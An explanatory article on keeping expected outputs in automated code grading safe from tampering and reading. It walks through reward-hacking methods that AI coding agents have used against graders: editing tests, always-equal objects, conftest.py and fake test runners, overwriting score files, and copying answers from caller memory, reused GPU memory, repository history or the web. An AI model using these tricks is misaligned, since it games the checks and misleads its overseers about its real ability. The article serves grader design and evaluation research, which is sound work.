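# Integrity and secrecy of expected outputs in automated code grading

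## What it means to protect an expected output

In automated code grading, a program runs code written for a set task on chosen inputs and compares the results with answers prepared in advance. Universities grade programming homework this way, and programming contests use it to rank entrants. Data competitions similarly score predictions against labels that the organisers withhold. AI companies and researchers use the method to measure coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and edit code on their own, and to train them by rewarding them for passing the tests.

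Automated grading depends on the expected outputs. A student who can change them can make a wrong program pass, and even a student who can only read them can write a program that prints them without computing anything. Preventing changes and preventing reading require different protections, and it is easy to put one in place and believe it covers both.

The *solver* is the student, contestant or AI agent that writes the submitted code. The *grader* is the program that runs this code, compares its output with the *expected output* (the stored or computed answer) and records a *verdict*, which is a pass, a fail or a score.

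### One grading run

Take a first-year exercise. The solver must write a function `root(x)` that returns the square root of `x` without calling the language's built-in square-root function. The instructor tests it on five inputs:

| Input | Expected output |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.414214 |
| 3 | 1.732051 |
| 5 | 2.236068 |
| 7 | 2.645751 |
| 10 | 3.162278 |

The right-hand column comes from a *reference implementation*, a trusted program that produces expected outputs from inputs. Here it is the built-in function the student may not use, with its output rounded to six decimals. Since correct methods round differently, the grader also allows a *tolerance*, accepting any answer within 0.0001 of the expected output.

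The grader runs the submitted program on the input 2. Suppose the program returns 1.41421. The grader looks up the expected output, 1.414214, finds a difference of 0.000004 and marks the case as passed. It does the same for the other four inputs, then records the verdict, which is either a pass, if all five cases passed, or a score such as 4 out of 5.

Contest systems store the expected output in a separate file from the input. Kattis' *Problem Package Format* (2023), a specification for sharing contest and course problems, gives each test case an input file ending in `.in` and an answer file ending in `.ans`. The judging system pipes the `.in` file to the submission, then passes the submission's output and the `.ans` file to a separate program called the output validator. The validator exits with code 42 if the output is correct and 43 if it is wrong. Any other code means the validator malfunctioned,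 so a crash can't be mistaken for a verdict.

A submission that computes square roots must receive the input 2, but it never needs the expected output, 1.414214. Any grader must therefore reveal each input to the program it is testing, but can in principle withhold the expected output. The Kattis format requires that the submission's working directory contain no test data except files that a test case explicitly supplies as input. Data competitions similarly release the test inputs and withhold the labels.

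Ordinary unit tests usually put expected outputs within reach of the code being graded. A typical test for a square-root exercise would read `assert abs(root(2) - 1.414214) <= 0.0001`, which puts the input and the expected output on one line, usually in the same running process as the submitted code. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks. The agent must extend a small scripting language so that taking every second letter of "abcdef" returns "ace". The tests contain the string "ace", so an agent that reads them can write that string into its code without implementing the feature. The paper proposes a framework called SplitBench, in which a trusted component sends only the inputs to the environment where the agent's code runs, then collects the outputs and compares them with the expected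 ones elsewhere. The grading code can then be public, and only the hidden test data and a random seed have to stay secret.

### Integrity and secrecy

*Integrity* means that the solver cannot change the expected output without being stopped or detected. The term comes from computer security. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines integrity as guarding against improper modification or destruction of information. *Secrecy* means that a specified party cannot read the expected output before a specified time. A grader can have both properties, only integrity, only secrecy, or neither.

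| | Solver can read the expected output | Solver cannot read the expected output |
|---|---|---|
| **Solver can change it** | Unit tests in a project folder that a coding agent may edit. *Open cheats:* overwrite 1.414214 with whatever `root(2)` returns, or copy it. | An instructor's answer file, locked against reading but sitting in a folder that the student controls. *Open cheat:* delete the file and put another in its place. |
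| **Solver cannot change it** | Sample cases printed in a contest problem. *Open cheat:* a lookup table that returns the printed answer for each printed input. | Secret cases on a contest judge's server. *Open cheats:* work the answers out from returned scores, or attack the comparison instead. |

As the top right cell shows, a student can make a useful change to the answer file without being able to read it, because the student doesn't need the old values. If the student overwrites the file with five 1s, a broken `root` that returns 1 for every input passes all five cases.

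Atinafu and Cohen (2026) built and attacked all four cases in *RewardHackingAgents*. Their tasks ask an agent to improve a machine-learning model, and the expected outputs are the labels of a held-out test set. The first regime lets the agent edit the evaluation code and read the held-out data. The second blocks only the editing, the third blocks only the reading, and the fourth blocks both. A scripted attacker ran 120 times per regime on each of two language models. Both cheats succeeded every time in the first regime. Blocking one cheat reduced its success rate to zero but left the other's at 100 per cent, and only the fourth regime stopped both. Atinafu and Cohen call the two cheats "independent failure modes".

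The scripts were written to perform exactly these two cheats, so the round numbers are expected. The experiment shows that neither protection blocks the cheat the other is meant to stop, but it does not measure how often agents cheat. When the same models worked without a script, they tried to tamper with the evaluator in half of the episodes and never tried to read the held-out data. However, one of the two models was TinyLlama, which is very small, and more capable agents may well behave differently.

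*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) reviews records from training a model on software-repair tasks, in an environment from which the team had already removed several known leaks. The model tampered with tests in 3.7 per cent of its attempts and retrieved some artifact of the solution in 4.3 per cent. It solved about 60 per cent of tasks overall, with a higher rate when it retrieved an artifact (72 per cent) and a lower one when it tampered (47 per cent). These correlations are weak, and an agent may turn to tampering because it is already failing.

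Integrity, as defined here, protects only the expected output. This is necessary for a trustworthy verdict but far from sufficient, because the verdict also depends on the code that compares outputs, computes the score and reports results. In *RewardHackingAgents* the tampering agent rewrites the code that computes the score and leaves the labels alone. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave agents tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so that any pass reveals cheating. Some agents returned a specially built object in place of a plain value. The object redefines equality so that every comparison with it comes out true. A version of `root` that did this could pass all five tests without reading or changing the expected outputs. Houlamy and colleagues describe a blunter method for SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bugs in open-source software. The submission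 adds a configuration file that rewrites each test's reported outcome.

### Secrecy from whom, and until when

The claim that an expected output is "secret" is incomplete unless it is clear who or what the output is kept from. NIST's glossary defines the related term confidentiality as the property that information is not disclosed to unauthorised ["individuals, entities, or processes"](NIST).

The last item in that list, processes, matters most in grading because the submitted code is itself a process and can often read things its author cannot.

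Suppose the instructor never shows the five expected outputs to anyone, but the grader loads them all into memory and then calls `root` in the same process. Neither the student nor the public can see the answers, but the student's code can search for them. AI agents have done this. Houlamy and colleagues cite a case reported by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which a model's code inspected the chain of function calls that led to it and took the answer the scoring program had already calculated.

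In the opposite case, anyone can find the answer on the web, but it is missing from the solver's machine. SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, consists of bugs that the maintainers of public software fixed long ago, so the repairs can be downloaded. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran the benchmark with internet access so that agents could install packages, and later found that OpenAI's model o3 had used the connection to fetch newer versions of the code it was meant to repair. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* commits the centre to running coding evaluations fully offline, which keeps the agent from downloading the repair while it works, even though the repair remains public. According to CAISI's *Background*, Scale AI found that blocking Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, lowered models' performance by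 about 15 per cent. Working offline does not help, however, if the model saw the answer during training and can recall it.

The need for secrecy is also temporary. The Kattis format has an `embargo_until` field for the date before which nobody should publish a problem package. Publishing test data after the contest closes does not harm that contest, and it lets entrants check the judges' work. An instructor can likewise safely post the five square roots after the deadline, unless next year's class will get the same exercise.

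With coding agents, it is easy to stop protecting expected outputs too early. An agent may stop working before the grader brings in the tests, but its code runs afterward, and Houlamy and colleagues assume an attacker that keeps acting through its code. The expected outputs of a run must therefore stay out of reach until the grader has collected the last output, and longer if anyone will face the same test again. A software repository's history can also reveal the answer, since a careless copy may include the later commit that fixed the bug. The Qwen Team removes commits made after the date of the change that the agent has to reproduce.

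### Hash functions and digests

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length value, the *digest*. The same data always gives the same digest. NIST's glossary entry *Cryptographic hash function* lists two properties that an approved function should have. It should be one-way, meaning that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given digest, and collision-resistant, meaning that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same digest. Graders use digests for two purposes that are easy to confuse.

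The first use of a hash is to detect changes. The instructor computes the digest of the file that holds the five expected outputs and stores it where the student can't write. Before grading, the grader computes the digest again, and a mismatch means that somebody has altered the file. NIST's *Secure Hash Standard* (2015) gives this purpose for digests, and Atinafu and Cohen use a hash this way to detect edits to the evaluation script. The digest provides integrity by detection but no secrecy, so the student may still read the answer file.

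The second purpose is to hide an answer. The instructor gives out the digest of "1.414214" instead of the number, and students check their answers by hashing them and comparing digests. This hides the answer only if the hash function is one-way and the answer is hard to guess. It does not provide integrity by itself, because a student who can edit the homework notebook containing the digest can replace it with the digest of a wrong answer. This is again the case in the top right cell of the table.

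### CAISI's two categories

Evaluators of AI agents often classify cheating differently. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written by Hamin and Edelman for CAISI, distinguishes solution contamination, where a model accesses information that improperly reveals the solution, from grader gaming, where it exploits a gap in the automated scoring to score highly without doing the intended task. These categories only sometimes match failures of secrecy and integrity, respectively. Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, asks the agent to find a secret string, and CAISI discovered that agents had found one in a configuration file they could access. That string is the expected output itself, so this contamination was also a failure of secrecy. An agent that edits a test file to change an expected output is gaming the grader by attacking integrity. CAISI saw agents try this on SWE-bench Verified, but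 they failed because the scoring system restores the test files first.

In other cases the two schemes do not match. When o3 downloaded a repaired version of a library, it obtained a solution, but the expected outputs in the tests could have stayed secret. The equivalent in the square-root exercise is copying a classmate's function. Some grader gaming does not involve reading or changing an expected output. In CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, where an agent must exploit a particular software flaw, one task counted as solved once the target server stopped responding, and GPT-4o met that condition by flooding the server with random data instead of exploiting the flaw.

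A solver who hard-codes a table of the five expected outputs into `root` needs to read them but doesn't change them, yet CAISI treats hard-coded test values as grader gaming. That is defensible on CAISI's terms, since tests left in plain view reveal nothing "improperly". CAISI classifies a cheat by how it defeats the evaluation, whereas integrity and secrecy describe what the solver could do to the expected output beforehand. The second description is more useful for choosing a defence. CAISI's own advice on hard-coding supports this, since it suggests a secrecy measure, adding held-out tests that check different values from the ones the agent can see.

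## Leaving expected outputs readable and preventing changes to them

The simplest way to run the square-root exercise is to hand out the tests. The instructor puts the five inputs and the five expected outputs in each student's project folder and announces that the same tests will determine the marks. The tests are then no longer secret, and the instructor only has to make sure that nobody changes the numbers.

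### Why leave the answers in view

A student whose `root(10)` returns 3.16 fails the last case. If the student can see that the expected output was 3.162278, they can infer that their loop probably stops too early. A bare "fail" would give them no clue. In *Considerations in Automated Marking*, Fenwick (2015) argues for letting students read the tests, based on experience with a programming course of more than 400 students at the University of Queensland. Students there get a set of public tests soon after the assignment comes out. They can reproduce failures while debugging, and they can write and share more tests. Afterward, they can rerun the marking to see where they lost marks.

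Readable answers also expose the instructor's mistakes. Suppose the instructor swaps two digits, so that the expected output for 5 is 2.263068 instead of 2.236068. Every correct program now fails that case. A student who can see the answer can find the error with a calculator, and Fenwick wants students to report any contradiction between the tests and the specification. If the answers are hidden, the instructor has to find the error alone, perhaps by noticing that hardly anyone passes. Tests for coding agents have this problem too. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026), which introduces a benchmark of long programming jobs, cites an OpenAI review that flagged 61.1 per cent of sampled SWE-bench tasks for tests that may reject valid solutions.

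Agents also solve more tasks honestly when they can see the tests. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating on their impossible tasks fell almost to zero, but the models also legitimately solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Success recovered when the models could read the tests but could not make lasting changes to them.

Fenwick, however, bases the marks in his course on a second, hidden set of tests, because some students write code to satisfy the public tests and ignore the specification. He would eventually reveal the hidden set so that students can check their marks.

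### File permissions and read-only mounts

Linux and similar operating systems record who may read and who may write to each file. If the instructor owns the answer file and students may only read it, a student who tries to replace 1.414214 with 1 gets an error. Any program the student runs gets the same error, since a program normally has the rights of whoever starts it.

At grading time, the grader starts the submitted program, `root`. If the grader runs it under the instructor's account, the program can write to everything the instructor can. The grader therefore has to run submissions under a separate account with few rights.

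Making a file read-only does not prevent its deletion, because permission to delete a file depends on the folder that contains it. Gradema's *Security of Autograder*, part of the documentation for an autograder used in programming courses, gives an example in which a user makes a results file read-only and can no longer write to it, but can still delete it. A student with write access to the folder could delete a read-only answer file in the same way and create another with the same name.

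A read-only mount closes this gap. The operating system attaches a whole folder or disk in a mode that blocks every write, deletion and renaming inside it, whoever owns the files. An administrator may be able to undo the mount, and some coding agents have administrator rights. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built an AI system to search agent benchmarks for ways to cheat. Their paper, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, lists such excessive permissions among eight recurring flaws. The mount is safest when set up outside the environment where the agent works.

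Both protections apply only to a particular file. A student who can change the grader's path to the expected outputs can make it read a different file without altering the original.

### Comparing the file with a protected copy

A grader that cannot prevent changes can check for them by comparing the solver's copy with one the solver cannot reach. This idea is about as old as automated grading. *Automatic Grading Programs* (Forsythe and Wirth, 1965) prints the code of a grader for an exercise similar to the square-root one, in which students at Stanford wrote a procedure to find where a function crosses zero. The students' programs and the grader were compiled together as one program. The grader kept its own values for the search interval and the tolerance, gave the student's procedure copies, and compared the two sets when the procedure had finished. It started from a grade of 100 and deducted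 3 points for an altered interval and 5 for an altered tolerance. Whether or not the tolerance had been altered, the grader used its own value to judge the answer.

Forsythe and Wirth describe how a careless student might change the tolerance by accident. Their programming language, ALGOL, could give a procedure access to a variable itself instead of a copy of its value. According to Fenwick, they and Jack Hollingsworth, who described an automatic grader in 1960, recognised that student code could interfere with the testing but did not consider it a major issue.

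A digest allows the same comparison without a second copy of the file. Before releasing the answer file, the instructor computes its digest and stores that short value on the grading server. Just before grading, the server computes the digest of the file in the student's folder and stops if the two digests differ. The comparison detects an edit to even one digit, but it cannot show which digit changed or restore the old one.

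*sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026) uses a digest to protect the grader itself. In its benchmark of 60 software-engineering tasks, an AI model grades each attempt against a list of criteria that the agent never sees. Grading runs in the same container, an isolated environment with its own files and programs, where the agent has just been working. Since the agent could have replaced the grading program there, the system compares that program's digest with the digest of the official release. It also records other signs of tampering, such as altered system packages, a reward file that exists before grading starts, or settings that change how the agent's edits appear. Gradema currently has no such check. According to its security notes, a student who can change the autograder's files can easily get any grade, and the developers still need to reimplement the hashing protection.

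A digest check fails if the digest is stored beside the file it protects. Hash functions are public and need no password, so a student who changes 1.414214 to 1 in the expected output can replace the old digest with one computed from the edited file.

The check can also come too early. If the grader verifies the answer file and then calls `root(2)`, the submitted code can write five new numbers into the file before the grader reopens it for the comparison. This is called a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. To avoid it, the grader should read the file once, check the digest of what it has read, and compare the submission's output with those same values, held in memory that the submission cannot reach. A program that the solver started earlier and left running could make the same late change. Heiner and colleagues stop leftover processes before grading, after the automatic checks, and when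 the grader finishes.

If the code for the check is in a file that the student can edit, such as `grade.py`, the student can delete the check. Adding a digest of `grade.py` doesn't help if `grade.py` is the program that verifies it. A program that the student cannot change has to start the checking.

### Restoring the tests before grading

A grader with a clean copy of the tests can replace the solver's version with its own and run that, so it does not need to check for changes. Students can then edit their local tests, perhaps to add a case for `root(0)`, without affecting their grade.

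Zhong and colleagues used this method in their read-only condition, in which the grader reversed any edits to the tests before scoring. How much it helps depends on how often an agent cheats by editing the tests. When edits were allowed to stand, editing made up more than 79 per cent of the successful cheats by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder on one version of the impossible SWE-bench tasks. GPT-5 and o3 used editing and three other methods, each for more than 14 per cent of their cheats, so the three methods that leave the tests alone made up over 42 per cent. These shares are approximate because another model, Claude Opus 4, sorted the transcripts. They also may not hold when edits are reversed, since a model that finds its edits undone may try something else.

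Restoring files protects only the files on the grader's list. SWE-bench resets every file that the official tests modify, but Wang and colleagues point out that it leaves other files the agent has added. This makes the configuration-file attack on SWE-bench possible. Pytest, a common testing tool for Python, automatically loads a file called `conftest.py` from a project's top folder, and the attack needs only nine lines in that file.

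A safer method is to start from a clean project and copy in only the files that the solver had to write. For the square-root exercise, that means copying just `root.py`. This is harder with SWE-bench, where a legitimate fix may change almost any file in the project.

### Grading in a separate container

Multi-step SWE, the benchmark that Zeng and colleagues introduced in November 2026, moves all grading elsewhere. Each of its 69 tasks is a chain of 5 to 15 steps in which an agent builds on its own earlier code, with two to four hours for each step. An attempt solves the task only if it passes every step. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of nine models, solved the task in 18.5 per cent of its attempts.

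After each step, the system copies the agent's project folder into a new container. The grader there rebuilds the program from the agent's source code and ignores any compiled version the agent left. If the agent has replaced the testing tool on its own machine, altered a system package or left a process running, none of that carries over to the new container.

Wang and colleagues provide evidence that this separation matters more than fixing individual weaknesses. They audited ten popular agent benchmarks and found cheats that gave near-perfect scores on nine of them. A coding agent then patched the benchmarks, and almost all of the original cheats stopped working. But when the auditing system attacked again, it found new ones, and only four of the patches had reduced the share of cheatable tasks by more than half. The patches held on benchmarks that already isolated the agent well, but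 were easy to get around where the agent and the grader shared an environment. A human engineer might have written better patches, but it is hard to see how any patch could secure a grader that runs in the same process as the code it grades.

Even when grading happens in a separate container, the grader still has to run the solver's code there, possibly alongside the tests and the file that will hold the score.

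### Attacks on the comparison

Even when all these protections hold, a submission can interfere with the comparison. The always-equal object that Zhong and colleagues observed works because Python lets programmers define how a new kind of object compares with other values, so the submission's own code determines whether its answer counts as equal. The tolerance test in the square-root exercise subtracts before it compares, but a submission can redefine subtraction for the object as well.

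This attack fails if the submission runs in its own process and sends its output to the grader as text. Text such as "1.41421" contains no code, so only the grader's code determines what counts as equal. Contest systems that follow the Kattis format work this way.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) groups the always-equal object with two other tricks against pytest, the `conftest.py` file and the early exit. The early exit exploits the number a program returns to the operating system when it ends, where 0 conventionally means success. If a grader uses this number as the verdict and runs the tests in the same process as the submission, the submission can pass by ending the process with a 0 before the first comparison. Gradema's notes describe one version of the attack and say that pytest is safe from it. That is true for Python's usual exit command,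 which raises an exception that pytest catches, but Python also has a lower-level command that ends the process immediately without raising an exception.

A better defence is to require proof that the tests ran. In Multi-step SWE, a step gets no credit if a group of tests runs fewer cases than it declares. The Kattis validator's unusual exit codes help in a similar way.

Zeng and colleagues found another way to falsify the results when they attacked early versions of their own graders. One of their tasks asks the agent to move Arquillian, a Java project, from Java 6 to Java 25. The grader used JUnit, a Java testing tool whose `JUnitCore` class runs the tests and reports the results. To find a class, Java searches an ordered list of locations, the classpath, and uses the first class with the right name. The attacking submission included its own `JUnitCore`, which reported every test as passing,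 so the step passed even though the tests themselves were correct. The grader now puts its own test runner first on the classpath, so Java finds it before anything the agent wrote.

### Attacks on the recorded score

Even if the grader compares the outputs correctly, the submission may be able to write to the place where the grader records the score. Gradema saves the score in `results.txt`, which the course's server collects when the grading script ends, even if the script failed. A submission can write 100 to this file and then make it read-only. When Gradema tries to record the true score, say 40, the operating system blocks the write, and the server collects the 100.

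Gradema solves this by deleting `results.txt` before writing to it, which works because a read-only file can still be deleted. But if the submission writes a score and then crashes the grader before the grader records its own, the false score survives. The notes describe this as unlikely, which is reasonable for a first-year class but less so for an agent that can try thousands of variations during training.

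The Multi-step SWE team attacked its own task of building a server for SMB, a protocol for sharing files over a network. A background process rewrote the reward file to contain a 1, the value for a pass, and the step passed without the attack needing to crash anything. Zeng and colleagues changed the grader so that the score travels through a channel the agent cannot write to. Their graders also run the agent's code under an account without permission to change the reward file, and end all of the agent's processes before computing the reward. Heiner and colleagues similarly take the grade directly from the grading program's output, never from a file the agent could have modified.

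Zeng and colleagues tested each new check against the attack that had prompted it, and against their reference solutions to make sure that it did not fail honest work. These tests show that the known attacks no longer succeed, but they give little evidence about attacks that nobody on the team thought of. Some attacks also don't involve changing anything. In a task to build a toolchain for the Go programming language, one of the team's submissions passed 62 of 133 cases by reading the expected outputs.

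## Copying an expected output that can be read but not changed

The submission that passed 62 of the Go cases did so because its code could read the expected outputs. It did not change the tests, the grader or the recorded score, so a check for tampering would have found nothing.

### Why integrity checks cannot catch a copy

A grader passes a program if, for every test input *x*, the program's output matches the expected output *y* to within the tolerance. A program can match *y* exactly by obtaining it and returning it, without computing anything or changing *y*. File permissions, digests and restored copies all guarantee that *y* is still the value the instructor chose, which is the value the copying program returns.

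In the square-root exercise, a table of five lines and a function that looks up values in it are enough:

```python
answers = {
    2: 1.414214,
    3: 1.732051,
    5: 2.236068,
    7: 2.645751,
    10: 3.162278,
}

def root(x):
    return answers[x]
```

All five cases pass, but `root(4)` crashes. The digest of the answer file is the same before and after grading. Tightening the tolerance to 0.000001 would make matters worse, because the grader would fail a program that computes the root and returns 1.41421, but still pass the table.

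A lookup table can be a legitimate solution. An exercise that asks for the number of days in a given month of a non-leap year has only twelve possible inputs, so a table of twelve answers is a correct program. In the square-root exercise, the five tests are only a sample of the possible inputs. Copying their expected outputs misleads the instructor, who sees five right answers and infers that `root` also works on numbers nobody tested.

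The student who typed in this table had to know the inputs as well as the answers, so the submission would fail if the instructor changed the inputs. Submitted code can instead look up the answer while the grader is running it. A version of `root` that opens the answer file and returns the matching line would pass even with new inputs.

Atinafu and Cohen tested the copying argument on three tasks: predicting credit risk from tabular data, classifying small images and judging the sentiment of sentences. In the regime that protected only the evaluation, their system computed the score with a clean copy of the evaluation script, kept outside the agent's workspace. The scripted attacker could still read the held-out data. A model trained on the test labels can predict them well, so its score will be high even when trusted code computes it. The system caught the leak only because it also logged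 which files the training code opened.

With unscripted agents, blocking those reads raised the median running time by a few per cent. Locking the evaluation raised it by roughly 25 to 31 per cent, partly because these agents ran the evaluation many times and each run set off more trusted checks. When the agent changed nothing, the two protections together added about 2 per cent to the running time. The logging can miss reads by a program that another program starts, which weakens the finding that unscripted agents never tried to read the held-out data.

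Outside such experiments, submissions and agents have obtained answers from files on disk, the grader's memory, a project's history and the web. The answers may also have been in a model's training data.

### Files on disk

Zeng and colleagues wrote the Go submission themselves to attack an early version of their grader, so it shows that such an attack was possible, not that agents choose to attempt one. The submission, a C program, opened the expected outputs by absolute path (a file's full address from the top of the disk). Those files were never in the agent's workspace, and the program could reach them only during grading, when the submitted code ran in the grader's own container.

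This is why a separate container does not by itself keep the expected outputs secret, though it does much to protect their integrity. The team fixed this by running the graded code without administrator rights and letting only the administrator account read the expected outputs.

### The grader's memory

File permissions don't protect an answer that the grader has already loaded into memory it shares with the submission. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a clear case. o3 had to write a fast kernel, a program that runs on a graphics processor (GPU), to compute prefix sums. These are running totals, so the list 3, 1, 4 becomes 3, 4, 8. The scorer computed the correct result and compared o3's result with it.

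When one Python function calls another, the caller's variables stay in memory until the call ends, and the called function can inspect them. The function that o3 wrote searched the chain of callers for the variable that held the scorer's answer and returned that answer. It also disabled the synchronisation that makes the timer wait for the GPU to finish, so the program seemed to run almost infinitely fast. This second trick interferes with the speed measurement, so only the first is copying.

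Testing with new inputs would not have exposed the copying, because the scorer already held the correct answer for whatever input it used. Running the function by hand might not have exposed it either, because the function was written to restore synchronisation and compute the totals with a real kernel if it found no stored answer. METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time.

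Submissions can also get an answer from memory without searching for it. In February 2025 Sakana AI presented a system that uses language models to write GPU kernels, then improves them by evolutionary search, keeping and recombining the fastest correct ones. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported that some kernels ran at least 50 times faster than the standard versions. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), outsiders who analysed the kernels could not confirm the company's speed-ups. Sakana now acknowledges in its paper that the system found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a small percentage of cases.

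That admission leaves open what the memory contained. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) fills the gap for one of the kernels, which was supposed to multiply triangular matrices: the memory still held the reference implementation's output. PyTorch, the software library that ran the tests, reuses freed blocks of GPU memory without erasing them. The exploit works in three steps:

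1. The grader runs the reference implementation, which writes the correct result into a block of memory.
2. PyTorch marks the block as free, with the result still in it.
3. The submission requests an empty block of the same size, receives this one and returns it untouched.

The same problem has appeared elsewhere. Sakana had used KernelBench, a public set of GPU programming tasks developed by Stanford Scaling Intelligence. The developers' update, *KernelBench v0.1*, includes among the common ways of cheating kernels that compute nothing and pass because reused memory still holds the correct answer. For *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), METR removed a suspiciously fast result that it believed had the same cause. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) traces the problem to KernelBench running the reference implementation before the submission.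 If the submission ran first, memory would not yet hold a fresh answer for it to copy.

It's hard to say how much this flaw alone inflated the results. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) excluded every KernelBench task with a known loophole, and the average speed-up of their own newer system fell from 3.13 times to 1.49 times. That drop reflects all the loopholes together, including tasks whose correct output is nearly constant.

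This kind of copying can happen without anyone intending it. An evolutionary search keeps kernels that pass and run fast, and a kernel that does nothing runs very fast. If the grader leaves expected outputs where submissions can read them, the search can therefore select for copying. Submissions can also reuse their own earlier answers by caching them for inputs that the grader repeats.

### Repository history and the web

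On benchmarks built from old bugs, such as SWE-bench, agents that copy usually copy the published fix rather than an expected output. The copied fix also works on new inputs, just as a classmate's `root` also gives the right answer for 4, so such tests don't reveal the copying. The grader is right to accept the program, but its verdict is misleading as evidence of the agent's ability.

Poolside, a company that develops coding models, met this problem during training. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes a model whose score on SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench, jumped over a weekend to about 64 per cent. That score would have put it at the top of the public ranking, above much larger models, but its scores on other benchmarks showed no such jump. The project folders still contained the version history from after the bug,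 and the model had searched that history for the fix.

After the team deleted the later history, agents tried to find the project on GitHub. Blocking GitHub was awkward because the benchmark needed it to install software during set-up and grading. Where the team did block it, agents looked in web archives, on another code-hosting site and in package registries. Many of these attempts failed, but each repair left other sources of the fix available, and some tasks can't be solved without web access.

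Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own coding models, measured how much such copying contributes to scores. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, 2026), an AI auditor read the records of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at SWE-bench Pro tasks. The auditor saw the task and everything the agent had done, but not whether the attempt passed. It judged that in 63 per cent of the successful attempts, the agent had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. The agent had found the fix on the web in 57 per cent of all attempts and had searched the project's history in 9 per cent.

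Cursor then reran the benchmark in a stricter environment. It removed the history before the agent started and blocked network access except to approved package registries.

| Model | SWE-bench Pro, usual environment | SWE-bench Pro, stricter environment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 points |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own) | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 points |

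If Opus 4.8 Max retrieved the fix in 63 per cent of its successes, those successes account for about 55 points of its score. The score fell by only 14.1 points when retrieval became harder, so the model could apparently solve most of those tasks without looking up the fix.

Part of the remaining 73 per cent may still come from copying. Package registries hold newer versions of the libraries that the agent has to repair, and in CAISI's runs o3 used a package manager, among other tools, to fetch such versions. Cursor left the registries open because agents need them to install software, and Jain describes the control as "best-effort". The model may also remember some fixes from training.

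Cursor has an interest in the result because it prefers its own benchmark, which is built from non-public code, though its own model lost the most points. Jain also notes that the gaps and the number of cheating attempts depended on the prompt, and that attempts increased when Cursor told the model to keep working without stopping.

Agents sometimes find the expected output itself on the web. One agent in Cursor's audit obtained the hidden test files and wrote the expected error message into its code. CAISI found that in a Cybench hacking challenge, GPT-5 downloaded a published walkthrough, searched it for the letters "HTB", which began that competition's secret strings, and submitted the string it found.

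### Training data

A model that saw a benchmark's answers during training can reproduce them without opening a file or a web page. CAISI treats this as a separate problem from copying during the evaluation. Memorization is harder to document because a record of the agent's actions shows nothing unusual, and a correct fix that arrives at once may come from memory or from skill.

Test designers can at least make memorised outputs less useful. Official test suites for programming languages and protocols are public, so an agent could have learned their expected outputs. Zeng and colleagues therefore also grade with modified tests, such as Ethereum blockchain tests with changed account balances, whose expected outputs the agent has never seen. An agent that remembers a working program can still pass the modified tests, because the program can compute the new outputs too. Most of their tasks also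 block the public network, but they accept that they cannot rule out memorisation, because the tasks come from public projects.

### How often agents copy

Hamin and Edelman give much lower rates than Cursor. They report the share of CAISI's evaluation runs in which an agent succeeded by cheating:

| Benchmark | How the agents cheated | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Searched the web for secret strings and walkthroughs | 0.3% |
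| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in the code | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's private version | Crashed the server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

Only the top two rows concern copying, and each is based on a few runs. On Cybench, GPT-5 found a solution online three times and o3 did so once. The 0.1 per cent on SWE-bench Verified represents two runs, both by o3. CAISI searched old records with an AI tool and had people confirm every success it counted, so the figures are lower bounds.

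These rates differ from Cursor's 63 per cent partly because CAISI divided by all runs, whereas Cursor counted only successful ones in its denominator. The benchmarks and prompts also differed, but the choice of model probably matters most. CAISI's records come from models available in 2025. In Cursor's tests, Opus 4.6 lost less than one point in the stricter environment, while the newer Opus 4.8 Max lost 14.1. The trend is not universal, since GPT models generally showed smaller gaps, but a low rate for one model is still poor evidence about its successor.

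Visible graders may encourage cheating. METR found that o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs on one set of tasks, HCAST, and more than 43 times as often on another, RE-Bench. These figures cover every kind of cheating, not just copying. One explanation METR offers is that o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made the function easier to bypass and may have given o3 the idea. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and the software around the model was different. *EvilGenie* (2025) also reports explicit cheating by two widely used coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

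### Telling solvers not to copy

If readable answers help honest solvers, as in Fenwick's course, an instructor might prefer to leave them readable and forbid copying. This may prevent most copying by people. METR also paid people to attempt its tasks, paying more for higher scores, and knows of only one who cheated as the models did. It cautions that people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

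Instructions have worked less well with o3. METR added four instructions, one at a time, to a RE-Bench task and ran the model 20 times with each. Asking o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs.

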